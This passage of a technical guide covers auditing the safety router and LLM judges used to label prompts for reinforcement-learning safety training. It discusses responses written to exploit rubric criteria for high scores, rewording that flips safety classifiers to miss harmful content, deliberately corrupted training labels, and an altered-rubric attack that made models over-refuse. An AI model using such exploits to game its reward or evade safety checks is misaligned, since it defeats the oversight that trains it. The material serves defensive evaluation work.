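Weaker judges may not change their verdict when a criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 medical conversations, reversed the meaning of a criterion, and had a 7-billion-parameter judge score the same response again. The verdict changed in only 17% of cases for responses from one model and 32% for another. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand.

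If a judge ignores its rubric, swapping the rubric will change few of its verdicts, and a team might conclude that its router's errors are harmless. They do no harm only because the judge can't apply the right rubric either. The team should therefore start by testing the judge on a few dozen prompts whose labels are obvious, where a refusal ought to win under one rubric and a full answer under the other. If the winner doesn't change with the rubric, the team should fix the judge before the router.

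The rubrics need checking too. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audit a rubric through the judge that uses it, and examine four things:

- whether each criterion is clear and covers a single behavior
- whether different judges agree when they apply it
- whether the rubric fits human preferences
- how easily a response can score highly while violating a criterion's purpose

In the last test, one model writes responses designed to exploit a criterion, and a judge scores them. A third model, without access to the scores, checks whether the high-scoring responses are real exploits.

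Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, and none was best on every measure. The rubrics with the least agreement between judges (0.32, where 1 is perfect) were the hardest to exploit, and attempts to exploit them succeeded 30% of the time. Another set had an agreement of 0.56 and a success rate of 52%. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that a rubric is safe to train on. When Roy and colleagues edited the criteria of their own rubrics, the success rate fell from 46% to 36% with almost no loss of agreement. These rates are approximate, because people confirmed only 73% of a sample of the exploits that the third model reported.

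*PReMISE* measures how many of a rubric's criteria apply to each prompt, which might expose a chemistry rubric assigned to a request for a poem. It doesn't test whether the prompt has the right rubric, though. A helpfulness rubric would pass on a harmful prompt, because accuracy and completeness apply to almost any request. Roy and colleagues also exclude safety rules that should override preferences, and leave the use of rubrics as training rewards to future work.

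This step mostly requires computation. Scoring 1,000 prompts with 16 responses each under two rubrics takes 32,000 judgments, and running each judgment three times to measure the noise raises the total to 96,000.

### Step 4: Change the wording and look for clusters

A router that depends on surface features will change its label when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword responses and recorded how often at least one new version changed a safety classifier's verdict. Across six open classifiers, the verdict changed for 36% to 75% of the responses that the classifier had confidently called unsafe, but for fewer than 1% of those it had confidently called safe. Several of the higher rates are round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that the confidently unsafe group was small. The test used responses,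 not prompts, but if prompts behave the same way, rewording will mostly make the router miss harmful prompts it would otherwise have caught.

Making the classifier more consistent doesn't necessarily make it safer. When Pinneri and Louizos trained classifiers to give every version of a response the average score, the verdicts became more stable, but the scores shifted toward "safe" and accuracy fell. A target that leaned toward the less safe scores in many cases avoided this, and accuracy rose by about 2.5% on average. A team that repairs an unstable router should therefore remeasure the router's miss rate.

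Translated prompts test whether the router works in other languages, which *HaloGuard 1.0* points out English results can't establish. Because the same request exists in every language, a change of label is easy to spot. But machine translation often loses expressions and cultural meanings that matter for safety, according to Zhao and colleagues, who built their benchmark's prompts directly in each language. A team would do well to use both kinds of prompt, because a router could pass every translated test and still miss a threat worded the way a native speaker would word it.

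Added context is harder to test because it can change the right label. Saying "I'm writing a thriller" before asking for working malware doesn't change the label under most policies, but saying that a file came from the user's own infected computer might change it. Weng and colleagues had three people certify that each rewritten policy kept its meaning. People should similarly decide whether new context ought to change a prompt's label before they see what the router does.

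The team should then sort all known misses by language, framing, topic and source dataset. Concentrated errors do the most damage under GRPO, so the team should measure the router's miss rate on each suspicious group separately. It can do this by writing new harmful prompts of that kind instead of searching for existing ones. If the router misses 8 of 10, its miss rate on such prompts is probably between 44% and 97%, which is high enough to act on. Testing 40 groups this way takes only 400 prompts. With that many groups, one or two may look bad by chance, so the team should repeat the test on any group that fails.

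Running the router on 500 prompts with ten variants each takes little compute, and among the rewordings, people have to read only those whose label changed. This step misses any cluster that depends on a feature nobody thought to vary. It also misses prompts that the router gets wrong in every version, because their labels never change.

### Step 5: Train small models on deliberate errors

The first four steps measure labels and scores, but only training can show whether the errors change a model's behavior. The team could train copies of a small model that differ only in their labels:

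| Labels | What the comparison with corrected labels shows |
|---|---|
| Corrected by people | |
| The router's own | The effect of its known errors |
| Corrected, then reversed at random at the router's error rates | The effect of the same number of errors when they are spread out |
| Corrected, then reversed throughout one cluster | The effect of concentrated errors |

Parts of this design have precedents. Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, measured how much each step of an image-classification pipeline mattered by choosing that step's method at random while optimizing the other steps. They defined the step's contribution as the average rise in error over the best pipeline. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), models trained on judgments made under an altered rubric came to refuse too often, which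 gives some reason to expect an effect from choosing the wrong rubric.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) is a useful template for a router experiment. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries under several rewards, keeping the starting model, optimizer, number of responses and training budget the same. They also designed their procedure to check the rubric against expert judgments before training. Scores within a group of responses differed only 6.5% of the time under a yes-or-no reward, compared with 44% under a more detailed one. A router experiment should also record how often scores differ within a group, because if the policy never complies, all the responses in each group may get the same score, and every set of labels could look equally safe.

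Chance differences between runs are the main obstacle. In Kumar and colleagues' safety training, described earlier, harmful response rates had standard deviations of 5 to 10 points across random seeds. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference takes about four runs for each set of labels if the standard deviation is 5 points, and about 16 if it is 10. Detecting a 3-point difference would take more than 40 runs for each set even if the standard deviation is 5. But an 80-point rise in harmful responses inside one cluster would probably show up in one or two runs, so the team should measure behavior in each cluster separately.

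This step will probably take the most compute. Four sets of labels with four runs each make 16 runs, and at 10,000 prompts per run and 16 responses per prompt, the judge has to score 2.56 million responses. Some of the resulting models may help with harmful requests, so the team must either restrict access to them or test an invented rule, such as refusing all questions about a fictional chemical. The invented rule is safer but provides weaker evidence about real harms, because the starting model has not already been trained to refuse such questions.

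A small model may also fail to recognize a cluster that a larger one would exploit. And if the people who corrected the labels shared the router's blind spots, both datasets would contain the same misses, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the effect of those misses.

### Step 6: Set limits and decide on repairs

The team needs more than a single limit on accuracy. It needs limits on misses for each level of harm, on false alarms for each group of users, and on the miss rate within any recognizable cluster. The threshold from the section on triage can guide the first two. The limit for clusters should be well below one-half, the miss rate at which standard GRPO starts to favor compliance, because the estimates will be rough. A 20% miss rate might be a sensible point to investigate.

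The audit also has to be able to check the limit on misses. If a team allows at most 100 misses among 961,400 prompts, a random sample of 2,000 can't confirm that the routing step meets that limit, even if the sample contains no misses.

The team should choose the limits and the sample size in advance, because repeating a test until the router passes makes the result meaningless. If the rule were that 2,000 random prompts must contain no misses, the router in the example would pass about 12% of the time. With a new sample after each failure and no fixes, it would have a 49% chance of passing within five attempts. Lewis and colleagues found a similar bias in legal review, where teams often check their estimated recall after every batch and stop as soon as it reaches the target. In their simplest example, a team that aims to find half of the relevant documents and uses a sample of ten finds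 only about 45% on average.

When an estimate exceeds its limit, the first thing to check is the audit itself. At Pinterest, the team responds to an alert by relabeling the same items and having experts examine the ones that influence the estimate most. If the labeling was at fault, the team corrects the figures for the affected days. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) adds a set of expert-labeled examples for comparing labelers and managing changes to the policy. A router team could use such a set whenever it changes the router or the written policy.

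If the problem is real, the repair depends on how far the error has spread. These rules are proposals:

| What the audit finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Scattered misses with no sign of a cluster | Correct the labels and continue |
| A cluster of misses that the policy has always refused | Remove the cluster from training until people have relabeled it |
| A cluster in which the log shows positive advantages for compliance | Correct the labels and return to a copy of the model saved before the first such update |
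| Wrong labels behind a stored set of comparisons | Rescore the responses under the right rubric and retrain the reward model |
| Too many false alarms for one group of users | Relabel the group's prompts, test the model on similar questions, and roll back if it has learned to refuse them |

Relabeling takes the least work of these repairs, and rescoring requires one judgment for each stored response. Rolling back means repeating some of the training, and how much depends on how often the team saves the model. If it saves a copy every 100 steps and discovers at step 1,000 that the bad updates began at step 730, it has to return to step 700 and repeat 300 steps.

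The team can use the log to trace only the updates that came from misses found in the audit. The restored model may already have learned from misses that the audit didn't find, so the team should test it on newly written harmful prompts of the same kind before training continues.
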